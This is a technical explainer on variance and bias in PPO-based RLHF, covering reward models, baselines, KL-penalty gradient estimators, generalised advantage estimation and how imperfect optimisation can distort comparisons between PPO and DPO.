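# High-variance policy gradients in PPO-based RLHF, and how imperfect optimisation affects comparisons of alignment methods

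## How PPO trains a language model on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare responses, a second network learns to predict which response they would prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce responses that the second network scores highly. The best-known versions use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the model in many small steps and computes each step from a batch of freshly sampled responses. Because each batch is limited, the direction of each step is partly random, and the final model can be well short of the best one that PPO's objective allows.

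Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied it to the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Their labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) still describe RLHF as the dominant approach to alignment, which means making a model's outputs fit human values and intentions.

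### From comparisons to a reward model

The process starts with a model already trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. People write examples of good answers, and supervised training on these examples produces the supervised fine-tuned model. For InstructGPT, the examples covered about 13,000 prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues next collected comparisons by asking their team of about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses yields 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The comparison data covered 33,000 prompts.

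A reward model turns these pairs into a score. It is usually a copy of the supervised model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

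Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other one.

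Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and set the zero point so that the human-written summaries scored zero on average. The choice of zero point still affects how noisy the later training is.

The resulting score roughly approximates human judgement. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of four fifths of the labellers. These models predicted those labellers' choices with 72% accuracy and the remaining labellers' choices with just under 70%.

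### The objective

From here on, the language model in training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. A frozen copy of the supervised model serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The aim is a high average reward at a small distance from the reference model:

$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

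The average runs over prompts from a dataset and responses sampled from the policy. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another; here it is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. It is convenient to fold the price into the reward of each response:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

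Two papers that compare training methods, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) and *REBEL* (2024), both set $\beta$ to 0.05 in PPO runs. With this penalty, a response that is a thousand times more likely under the policy than under the reference model loses about 0.35 points of reward. The best value of $\beta$ can vary with the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* lowers it to 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models, which benefited from the change, while runs with smaller ones did not.

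Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on. When outputs differ greatly from that text, the reward model's scores are a poor guide to quality, and a policy can earn high scores for incoherent writing.

### Why the objective needs a policy gradient

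Most neural network training differentiates a loss that is a smooth function of the parameters, which gives the direction in which to move each parameter. In RLHF, the reward model scores text that the policy produces by randomly drawing each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. A tiny change in the parameters shifts these probabilities smoothly, but the drawn token either stays the same or switches to a different one, so no useful derivative passes from the score back through the text. Some other generative models avoid this problem with the reparameterisation trick, which rewrites the random draw as a smooth function of the parameters and some independent noise. Srivastava and Aggarwal note that this does not work for discrete tokens.

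The expected reward itself is smooth, since it is a sum over all possible responses of probability times reward. Nobody can compute the sum. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, cite a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for the LLaMA models, and at that size there are about $10^{225}$ responses of 50 tokens. An identity from calculus, $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, helps here, because it turns the derivative of the sum into an average that a sample can approximate:

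$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

This is the policy gradient. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the change in parameters that makes the response $y$ more likely. To estimate the gradient, we sample responses, multiply this term by the reward for each one, and take the mean. (The reward $R$ also depends on $\pi_\theta$ through the penalty, but the extra derivative this creates averages to zero.) This estimator is called REINFORCE. Chaudhari and colleagues compare it with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same kind of update but only on human-approved responses, all weighted equally. The policy gradient also learns from bad responses, so it needs the reward to distinguish them from good ones.

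### One action or many

Text generation can be described as a reinforcement learning problem in two ways. In the token framing, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and a 50-token response is a sequence of 50 decisions. In the whole-response framing, the model is given a prompt, produces a complete response as a single decision, and receives one reward. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of one-decision problem a bandit.

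The reward fits the bandit description better, since people judge finished answers. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) shows what a reward model outputs on unfinished answers. For one sampled summary, the output was −4.87 at the first token, stayed negative for nearly the whole text, and reached 0.65 at the token that marks the end, where training takes its only reward-model score.

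Although Ouyang and colleagues call their setting a bandit environment, PPO works token by token. They apply the KL penalty at each token and train a network to predict reward from a partial response. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that this token-level approach is unnecessary because intermediate tokens have no true reward.

On paper the two framings agree. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so if every token carries the response's full reward as its weight, the token version gives exactly the REINFORCE estimate. They part ways once an algorithm gives different tokens different weights:

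$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Phi_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\,|\,x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, list several choices for the weight $\Phi_t$: the total reward, the reward from position $t$ onwards, or the reward from position $t$ onwards minus a reference value. The resulting gradient estimates have the same average but different variances.

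### Variance, bias and the critic

To illustrate the difference, suppose a policy can give only two responses to a single prompt, A with reward 10 and B with reward 12, and currently gives each with probability one half. The policy has a single parameter, and raising it makes B more likely. For this policy, $\nabla\log\pi$ is +0.5 when the sample is B and −0.5 when it is A.

The true gradient is the average of $12\times 0.5 = 6$ and $10\times(-0.5) = -5$, which is 0.5. B is better, so the parameter should rise a little. But a single sample gives either 6 or −5. Half the time the update is a large step in the wrong direction, because A also has a large positive reward and the formula makes A more likely whenever it is sampled. The estimates are right on average, but they vary widely around that average, which means the estimator has high variance. The plain formula can only reduce the error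 by using more samples, and it takes 121 of them to bring the typical error of the mean down to 0.5, the size of the true gradient.

If we subtract 11 from both rewards, B gives $1\times 0.5 = 0.5$ and A gives $(-1)\times(-0.5) = 0.5$, so every sample yields the exact gradient. The 11 is called a baseline. Subtracting it does not change the average gradient, because $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero and the baseline does not depend on which response was sampled. The reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so scores of 10 and 12 describe the same preferences as scores of −1 and 1, but they give a far noisier gradient unless something corrects for the shift.

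The subtraction leaves +1 for B and −1 for A. These values are the advantages, which measure how much better or worse each choice is than the policy's average from the same point. Real policies have countless possible responses of unequal probability, so no baseline removes all the noise, and nobody knows the average in advance. PPO therefore trains a critic, a second network that predicts the expected reward from the prompt and the text generated so far.

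Using a critic only as a baseline adds no bias. A critic can also stand in for rewards that have not arrived yet. If it expects 11.0 before a token and 11.4 after it, the token's estimated advantage is 0.4, regardless of how the rest of the response turned out. This removes a good deal of noise but makes the estimate depend on the critic's accuracy. In the toy case, suppose training used a critic's prediction in place of the observed reward, and the critic wrongly put B at 9. The average estimate would then be −0.25, which points in the wrong direction, and more samples would not correct it. This error is bias, and PPO uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE) to control how much of it to accept in return for lower variance.

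### One iteration of PPO

The numbers below are the settings that *REBEL* gives for PPO on the Reddit summarisation task.

1. Sample. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, with a batch size of 512.
2. Score. The reward model gives each finished response its number, and the program subtracts the KL penalty token by token, with $\beta$ at 0.05.
3. Estimate advantages. The critic predicts the expected reward at every position of every response, and GAE combines these predictions with the rewards into one advantage per token.
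4. Update the policy. The optimiser goes over the same batch four times, raising the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowering the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than about 20% from its value at the time of sampling.
5. Refit the critic. Its parameters move to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that the responses actually earned.

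The program then discards the batch, and the new policy generates another. Reusing each batch reduces sampling, which takes a lot of compute, but by the second pass the policy differs slightly from the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this using the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, but this ratio is easily distorted. Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, a common training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, because it would make the ratios differ from 1 even before the policy has changed.

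Ziegler and colleagues sampled two million responses per run. For summarisation, they used batches of 512 and made four passes over each batch, which works out to about 3,900 iterations and 15,600 updates.

Four networks take part:

| Model | Starting point | Changes during PPO? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | supervised fine-tuned model | yes |
| Reference model | supervised fine-tuned model | no |
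| Reward model | trained on human comparisons | no |
| Critic | usually a copy of the reward model | yes |

Holding all of these models at once takes a lot of memory, which influences how researchers set up training. Huang and colleagues moved the reference and reward models off the GPUs for their 6.9-billion-parameter runs. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable, which made it a poor critic. Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own parameters because updates to a shared network could partially destroy the policy's earlier training.

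### What counts as imperfect optimisation

Optimisation is imperfect whenever the policy a training run produces falls short of the one that would maximise the run's stated objective. The causes include noise in the gradient, bias from the critic, badly chosen settings, and stopping while the reward is still rising, which is common because computation is expensive.

In early work, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds (the starting values of the random number generator) sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, "making them hard to compare". For some experiments, they therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen distance. This makes the runs comparable in distance, but they no longer share exactly the same objective. Huang and colleagues needed more than 20 implementation details to reproduce the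 summarisation results of Stiennon and colleagues, and they report four seeds per model size, including failures.

A more recent example is *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which proposes retraining the reward model partway through PPO and scores the results with a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Waiting for more PPO updates before retraining gave better results, possibly because the critic is inaccurate early in training, though this is only the paper's hypothesis. The same experiments show that tuning $\beta$ raises the score of ordinary PPO, though not to the level of the proposed method. Because $\beta$ is part of the objective, this gain is not purely due to better optimisation, but a comparison against untuned PPO would still have overstated the new method's advantage.

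A flawed reward model is a separate problem from poor optimisation. Zheng and colleagues observed PPO runs in which the loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but people and GPT-4 judged the responses to be no better. The optimiser was increasing a reward that did not track response quality, and a stronger optimiser might have made the responses worse. A poor result from PPO can therefore come from poor optimisation or a flawed reward model, and the final win rate alone is not enough to tell which.

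The distinction matters most when researchers rank PPO against a method that works differently. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, the usual alternative to PPO. DPO trains the policy with a classification loss on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and it needs no separate reward model, no critic and no sampling during training.

Suppose that judges prefer a PPO model's answers to a fixed baseline's 60% of the time and a DPO model's 63% of the time, and that a better-tuned PPO run on the same reward model would have reached 70%. The published figures would correctly rank the DPO model higher, but they would be weak evidence that DPO is the better method. DPO's results also depend on its optimiser and settings, so a comparison can underrate DPO too. According to Rafailov and colleagues' derivation, DPO and PPO-based RLHF optimise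 the same KL-penalised objective. If that holds, a measured gap between them must come from something other than the objective, such as the noise and bias in PPO's updates, the tuning each method received, or the responses each one learned from.

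## Where the variance in the policy gradient comes from

The amount of noise in PPO's gradient estimate depends on the rewards and the baseline, and also on how probable and how long the sampled responses are. For one response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\, s(x,y), \qquad s(x,y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

Here $b(x)$ is the baseline, and statisticians call $s$ the score. (It is a different thing from the number a reward model gives a response.) The variance is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true gradient for the prompt, $g(x)$, added up over all parameters. For any baseline that does not depend on the sampled response, it works out as

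$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\,\|s\|^2\big] - \|g(x)\|^2$$

The baseline appears only in the first term. A response adds a lot of noise when its reward is far from the baseline and its score is large.

### A policy with two responses

Suppose the policy can give only two responses to a prompt. A single logit sets their probabilities, 0.9 for response A and 0.1 for response B. A earns a reward of 11 and B earns 10. The score function is 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B, so the true gradient is $0.9\times 11\times 0.1 + 0.1\times 10\times(-0.9) = 0.09$. The table gives the one-sample estimates for three baselines. The last column gives the number of samples needed to reduce the standard error to 0.009, a tenth of the true gradient.

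| Baseline | Estimate from A | Estimate from B | Variance | Samples needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.1 | −9 | 9.18 | about 113,000 |
| Expected reward, 10.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.058 | about 710 |
| Variance-minimising, 10.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 1 |

Most of the noise comes from the rare response, B. It is sampled one time in ten on average, but its score is nine times as large as A's. With the expected reward as the baseline, B accounts for 99.9% of the average squared estimate. A batch of eight samples has a 43% chance of containing no B, in which case the estimate is 0.01, a ninth of the true gradient.

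The last row of the table uses the baseline at which the derivative of the variance is zero:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}$$

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, give the derivation and trace the idea back to work from 1991. The formula is an average of the rewards that gives more weight to responses with large scores. In the example B's weight is nine times A's, which puts the baseline close to B's reward. Rewriting the variance around $b^*$ gives the cost of any other choice:

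$$\mathrm{Var}(b) = \mathrm{Var}(b^*) + \mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]\,(b-b^*)^2$$

The expected squared score here is 0.09. Using the expected reward as the baseline, which differs from $b^*$ by 0.8, adds $0.09\times 0.64 = 0.058$ to the variance. Using no baseline is equivalent to a difference of 10.1 and adds 9.18. The minimum variance is zero only because there are two responses; with three or more, a single baseline value usually cannot remove all the noise.

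The example contradicts *V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which calls the expected reward the theoretically optimal baseline. The expected reward is optimal only when a response's reward is uncorrelated with the squared size of its score, as in the earlier example where both responses had a probability of one half. The paper's main theorem is still useful because in practice training has to estimate the baseline. Its upper bound on the variance contains the baseline's mean squared error multiplied by the expected squared score, so the same error raises the bound more where scores are large.

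### Prompts, reward noise and the KL penalty

A real batch covers many prompts. If it has $n$ randomly chosen prompts and $K$ independent responses to each, the variance of the averaged estimate has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}_x\big[g(x)\big] + \frac{1}{nK}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat g\,|\,x)\big]$$

The first part exists because the best change in the parameters differs from prompt to prompt. It would remain even if we knew every prompt's gradient exactly, and no choice of $b(x)$ reduces it. The second part comes from sampling responses. If we sample 512 responses in total, the second part is the same whether we use 512 prompts with one response each or 128 prompts with four each, but the first part is four times as large with 128 prompts. Some methods sample several responses per prompt despite this increase because the extra responses also supply a baseline.

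Prompts also add noise indirectly. The average reward can be several points higher for one prompt than for another, so a single baseline for the whole dataset is too low for some prompts and too high for others. For each prompt, this error adds the squared-error term above to the variance.

Errors in the reward model mostly do not count as variance. A trained reward model gives the same response the same reward every time, so its errors change the objective, and more samples do not remove them. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds can disagree, but this adds variation between runs, not between updates within a run. The reward does add variance when it is random, for instance when a language model judges responses by sampling a verdict. Independent noise of variance $\tau^2$ adds $\tau^2\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$ to the variance, whatever the baseline. In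 the two-response example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.0225, and even a baseline of 10.1 does not remove it.

The KL penalty also varies with the sampled response, since $R$ contains $-\beta\ell$, where $\ell = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$. At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical, so $\ell$ is zero for every response and the penalty adds no noise. Later, if $\ell$ has a standard deviation of 10 across responses and $\beta$ is 0.05, the penalty has a standard deviation of 0.5. This doesn't necessarily raise the total variance, because training makes high-reward responses more likely, which raises their $\ell$, and the penalty then offsets part of the difference in reward. Under the policy that exactly maximises the objective, the penalty offsets all of the difference, so every response to a prompt has the same $R$.

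### Longer responses

The score of a response is the sum of the scores of its tokens, $s = \sum_t s_t$, with $s_t = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})$. Given the text so far, the next token's score averages to zero, because the probabilities of all possible tokens $v$ always add up to one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s_t\,|\,x,y_{<t}\big] = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v\,|\,x,y_{<t})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v\,|\,x,y_{<t}) = \nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_\theta(v\,|\,x,y_{<t}) = 0$$

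Take two positions $k<t$. By the time the policy draws $y_t$, the score $s_k$ is already fixed, so the average of the product $s_k\cdot s_t$ is $s_k$ times zero. Token scores at different positions are therefore uncorrelated, and the cross terms drop out of the expected squared norm:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \|s_t\|^2\Big]$$

No token's contribution is negative, so the sum tends to grow with length. If tokens contribute about equally, responses four times as long have four times the expected squared norm, and the same baseline error adds four times as much variance. The full variance may not be exactly proportional to length, because $(R-b)^2$ multiplies the squared score and can make the expected cross terms nonzero.

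Some tokens contribute far more than others, though. Li and colleagues approximate a token's contribution by its squared gradient with respect to the logits (the network's raw outputs for each token in the vocabulary), which equals $1 - 2\pi(y_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, drawing the likely one contributes 0.0002 and drawing the unlikely one contributes 1.96. If both have a probability of 0.5, the contribution is 0.5 whichever is drawn. A long stretch of predictable text can therefore add less than a few uncertain words. In their training runs on maths problems, responses of the same length had very different totals, and longer responses could have lower totals than shorter ones to the same prompt.

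The same experiments suggest that this noise can make training collapse. With responses of up to 8,192 tokens, standard critic-free methods often improved for hundreds of steps before the gradient surged and performance collapsed. Runs that sampled fewer responses per prompt collapsed early, which is consistent with variance being the cause. A growing mismatch between the policy being trained and the copy that generated the responses may also have contributed. These experiments used reasoning tasks with automatically checked answers, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues argue that in RLHF the variance is low in practice.

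### When the rewards barely differ

Learning can also be slow because the true gradient is tiny. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the gradient for a prompt:

$$\|g(x)\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_y[r(x,y)]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2}$$

The first factor contains the reward variance, the spread of the rewards over the policy's own responses. This is different from the variance of the gradient estimate, and a low reward variance is bad for learning. In the two-response example, the reward variance and the expected squared score are both 0.09, so the limit is 0.09, and the true gradient equals it.

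Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance over the training prompts under the initial policy. A thousandfold drop in $V$ therefore raises this minimum tenfold. They show that the higher derivatives are small as well as the initial gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins. The theorem assumes exact gradients and extremely small steps, so the slowness is not caused by sampling noise.

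A reward model's accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly, is a poor guide to its reward variance. If it gives every good response 0.501 and every bad one 0.500, its ranking is perfect but the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly while an almost completely inaccurate one raises it fast.

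In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, in place of human judgement to supply the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own responses. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with the reward differences between responses compressed but their ranking unchanged. All the rewards were on a common scale. The table shows three of the five trained models, along with ArmoRM and its compressed version.

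| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 50% own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 0% own responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

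They then trained the policy with RLOO for six epochs, three times per reward. RLOO has no critic and uses the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt as the baseline. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the rise in the true reward. The compressed version of ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, a trained reward model worked better than ArmoRM. It lost this lead with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained models and sometimes fell.

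These correlations rest on a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. The negative correlation for accuracy is therefore not a general finding, as they also point out. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest reward variance for every policy produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise accordingly. The best reward model also depended on the policy.

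This result complicates comparisons of alignment methods under a fixed training budget. With a low-variance reward model, a policy gradient run may stop far from its optimum. Best-of-N sampling picks the highest-reward response out of N, so it depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Switching to another reward model could therefore change which method performs better, even if both reward models rank every response identically.

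A weak signal is also harder to separate from noise in the rewards, because random noise from a judge does not shrink when the reward differences do. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and the best baseline, the two-response example needs about 280 samples to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the gradient. If B's reward is 10.99 instead of 10, it needs about 2.8 million. Without this noise, the number of samples needed would stay the same if all reward differences shrank together and the baseline stayed accurate, because the gradient and its sampling noise would shrink in proportion.

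*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) proposes spreading out the rewards before each update. The method modifies GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Before that step, the method replaces the rewards with the set of values that has the largest variance while keeping the same weighted mean, staying within fixed bounds and not reversing the ranking. The weights are the initial policy's probabilities for the responses. The new rewards take at most three distinct values: the upper bound, the lower bound and one in between. For four equally likely responses with rewards of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 and bounds of 0 and 1, the new rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The variance rises from 0.025 to 0.25,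 but the responses that scored 0.7 and 0.6 now have the same reward.

The experiments used a Pythia policy, two public reward models and groups of eight responses, with ArmoRM as the judge. Averaged over four runs, the modified version reached a higher ArmoRM reward than ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps. Higher reward variance may not be why. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so in the four-response example the advantages have a variance of 1 both before and after the change. Only their distribution changes, from about ±1.26 and ±0.63 to ±1. Both methods also used the same single learning rate, which may have suited one better than the other.

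### Errors in the gradient of the KL penalty

The KL penalty also needs a gradient, and some widely used implementations compute a biased estimate of it, which larger batches do not fix. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) describes two such errors.

The KL divergence itself is easy to estimate. The log-ratio $\ell$ of one sampled response is an unbiased estimate, often labelled k1. Many programs instead use k3, $\ell + e^{-\ell} - 1$, which has the same average because $e^{-\ell} = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ averages to one, and usually varies less. A third estimate, k2, is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2$, which is biased but has a small error when the two models are close.

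The first error is to use one of these estimates as a loss and differentiate it. The policy's probabilities appear in the formula for the KL divergence and also determine which responses we sample, but automatic differentiation accounts only for the formula. The derivative of an unbiased estimate of the divergence can therefore have a quite different average from the correct gradient, $\mathbb{E}[\ell\,s]$.

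If the two-response policy gives A a probability of 0.9, as before, and the reference model gives it 0.5, the correct KL gradient is 0.198. The positive sign means that the penalty lowers the probability of A, back towards the reference model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with four of these variants, and the last column of the table shows the results.

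| Use of the estimate | Average KL gradient in the example | Training in Shah and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k1 in the reward | 0.198 | stable |
| k1 as a loss | 0 | unstable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.202 | collapse |
| k3 as a loss | 0.400 | stable |
| k2 as a loss | 0.198 | not tested |

The derivative of k1 is the score, which averages to zero, so using k1 as a loss adds noise but no penalty. Differentiating k3 gives, on average, the gradient of the divergence with the two models swapped, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$. This still draws the policy towards the reference model, but combined with a reward, it leads to a different optimum. Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence.

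The sign flips when k3 is in the reward. The value of k3 is 2.39 for B and only 0.14 for A, because k3 is large for responses that the policy produces much less often than the reference model does. Penalising B makes it even rarer and moves the policy further from the reference model. This may explain the collapse in training.

PPO-based RLHF usually puts k1 in the reward, which makes the KL gradient correct on average when the responses come from the current policy. GRPO popularised using k3 as a loss instead, which gives a different gradient. Comparing this form of GRPO with DPO at the same $\beta$ therefore involves two different objectives, even if the paper gives only one.

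The second error concerns sequences. An early token affects which tokens follow, and so affects the KL penalty at later positions. Writing $\ell_u$ for the log-ratio of the token at position $u$, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t s_t \sum_{u\ge t} \ell_u\Big]$$

Computing the loss separately at each position leaves only the terms with $u=t$. The terms with $u<t$ average to zero by the same argument as for token scores, so omitting them reduces the variance without adding bias.

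Tang and Munos first tested the estimates on a small problem with 100 possible responses, where they could compute the exact answer. With correct gradients, the policy settled closer to the optimum when each update used more samples. With k3 as a loss, it approached the optimum of the swapped objective instead, and more samples did not bring it to the intended optimum.

For language models, the size of the effect depends on how far the policy moves. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems with $\beta$ at 0.001, k3 as a loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at each distance from the reference model. The two gradients are also close at short distances in the two-response example. If the reference model gives A a probability of 0.88, the correct gradient is 0.018 and the swapped one is 0.020. The difference was large when they trained the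 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, a task that starts far from its target. In that experiment, k3 as a loss did little to reduce the intended divergence, while the correct per-token gradient reduced it and the full sequence gradient reduced it faster.

Shah and colleagues found larger effects in ordinary reward training on maths problems, with two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and $\beta$ up to 1. With k1 as a loss, the Llama model was unstable at every value of $\beta$ they tried except 0.1. Putting k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, led to better results on maths problems and on science questions outside the training task.

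These properties hold only for responses sampled from the current policy. On PPO's later passes over a batch, even the gradient of k2 is biased, though generally less than the gradients of k1 and k3, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). Applying the probability-ratio correction to whole responses can restore the correct average, but Shah and colleagues warn that the ratio has high variance for long responses.

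## How PPO reduces the variance, and the bias this adds

PPO reduces variance mainly through the critic. GAE sets how much each advantage estimate relies on the critic's predictions and how much on the reward the response earned. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues developed GAE for simulated walking robots in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), and PPO-based RLHF uses it almost unchanged.

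### Generalised advantage estimation

Let $V_t$ be the critic's prediction just before token $t$, and $r_t$ the reward that arrives with that token. In RLHF, $r_t$ is the token's KL penalty, plus the reward model's score at the last token. The one-step error compares the critic's predictions before and after the token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the next value is zero. GAE adds up the errors from position $t$ onwards and shrinks each later one by another factor of $\lambda$:

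$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The general formula also has a discount factor $\gamma$ for later rewards, usually set to 1 in RLHF. Setting $\gamma$ below 1 adds bias even if the critic is perfect, whereas setting $\lambda$ below 1 adds bias only if the critic is wrong.

In this example, a response has three tokens, a final reward of 1 and no KL penalty. The critic's value estimates before each token are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The second row of the table changes the middle estimate to 0.3, which we assume is an error by the critic.

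| Critic values | $\delta_1, \delta_2, \delta_3$ | $\hat A_1$ at λ=1 | $\hat A_1$ at λ=0.5 | $\hat A_1$ at λ=0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.1 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.9 | −0.2, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.2 |

At λ=0 the mistake turns a good first token into a bad one. At λ=1 it has no effect, because the middle value enters $\delta_1$ with a plus sign and $\delta_2$ with a minus sign and cancels. Writing the sum out shows how much each number counts:

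$$\hat A_1 = -V_1 + (1-\lambda)V_2 + \lambda(1-\lambda)V_3 + \lambda^2 \times 1$$

An error in $V_1$ adds no bias at any λ, because the critic computes $V_1$ before the policy draws the first token, making it an ordinary baseline. $V_2$ depends on which token the policy drew, so an error in it distorts the comparison between that token and its alternatives.

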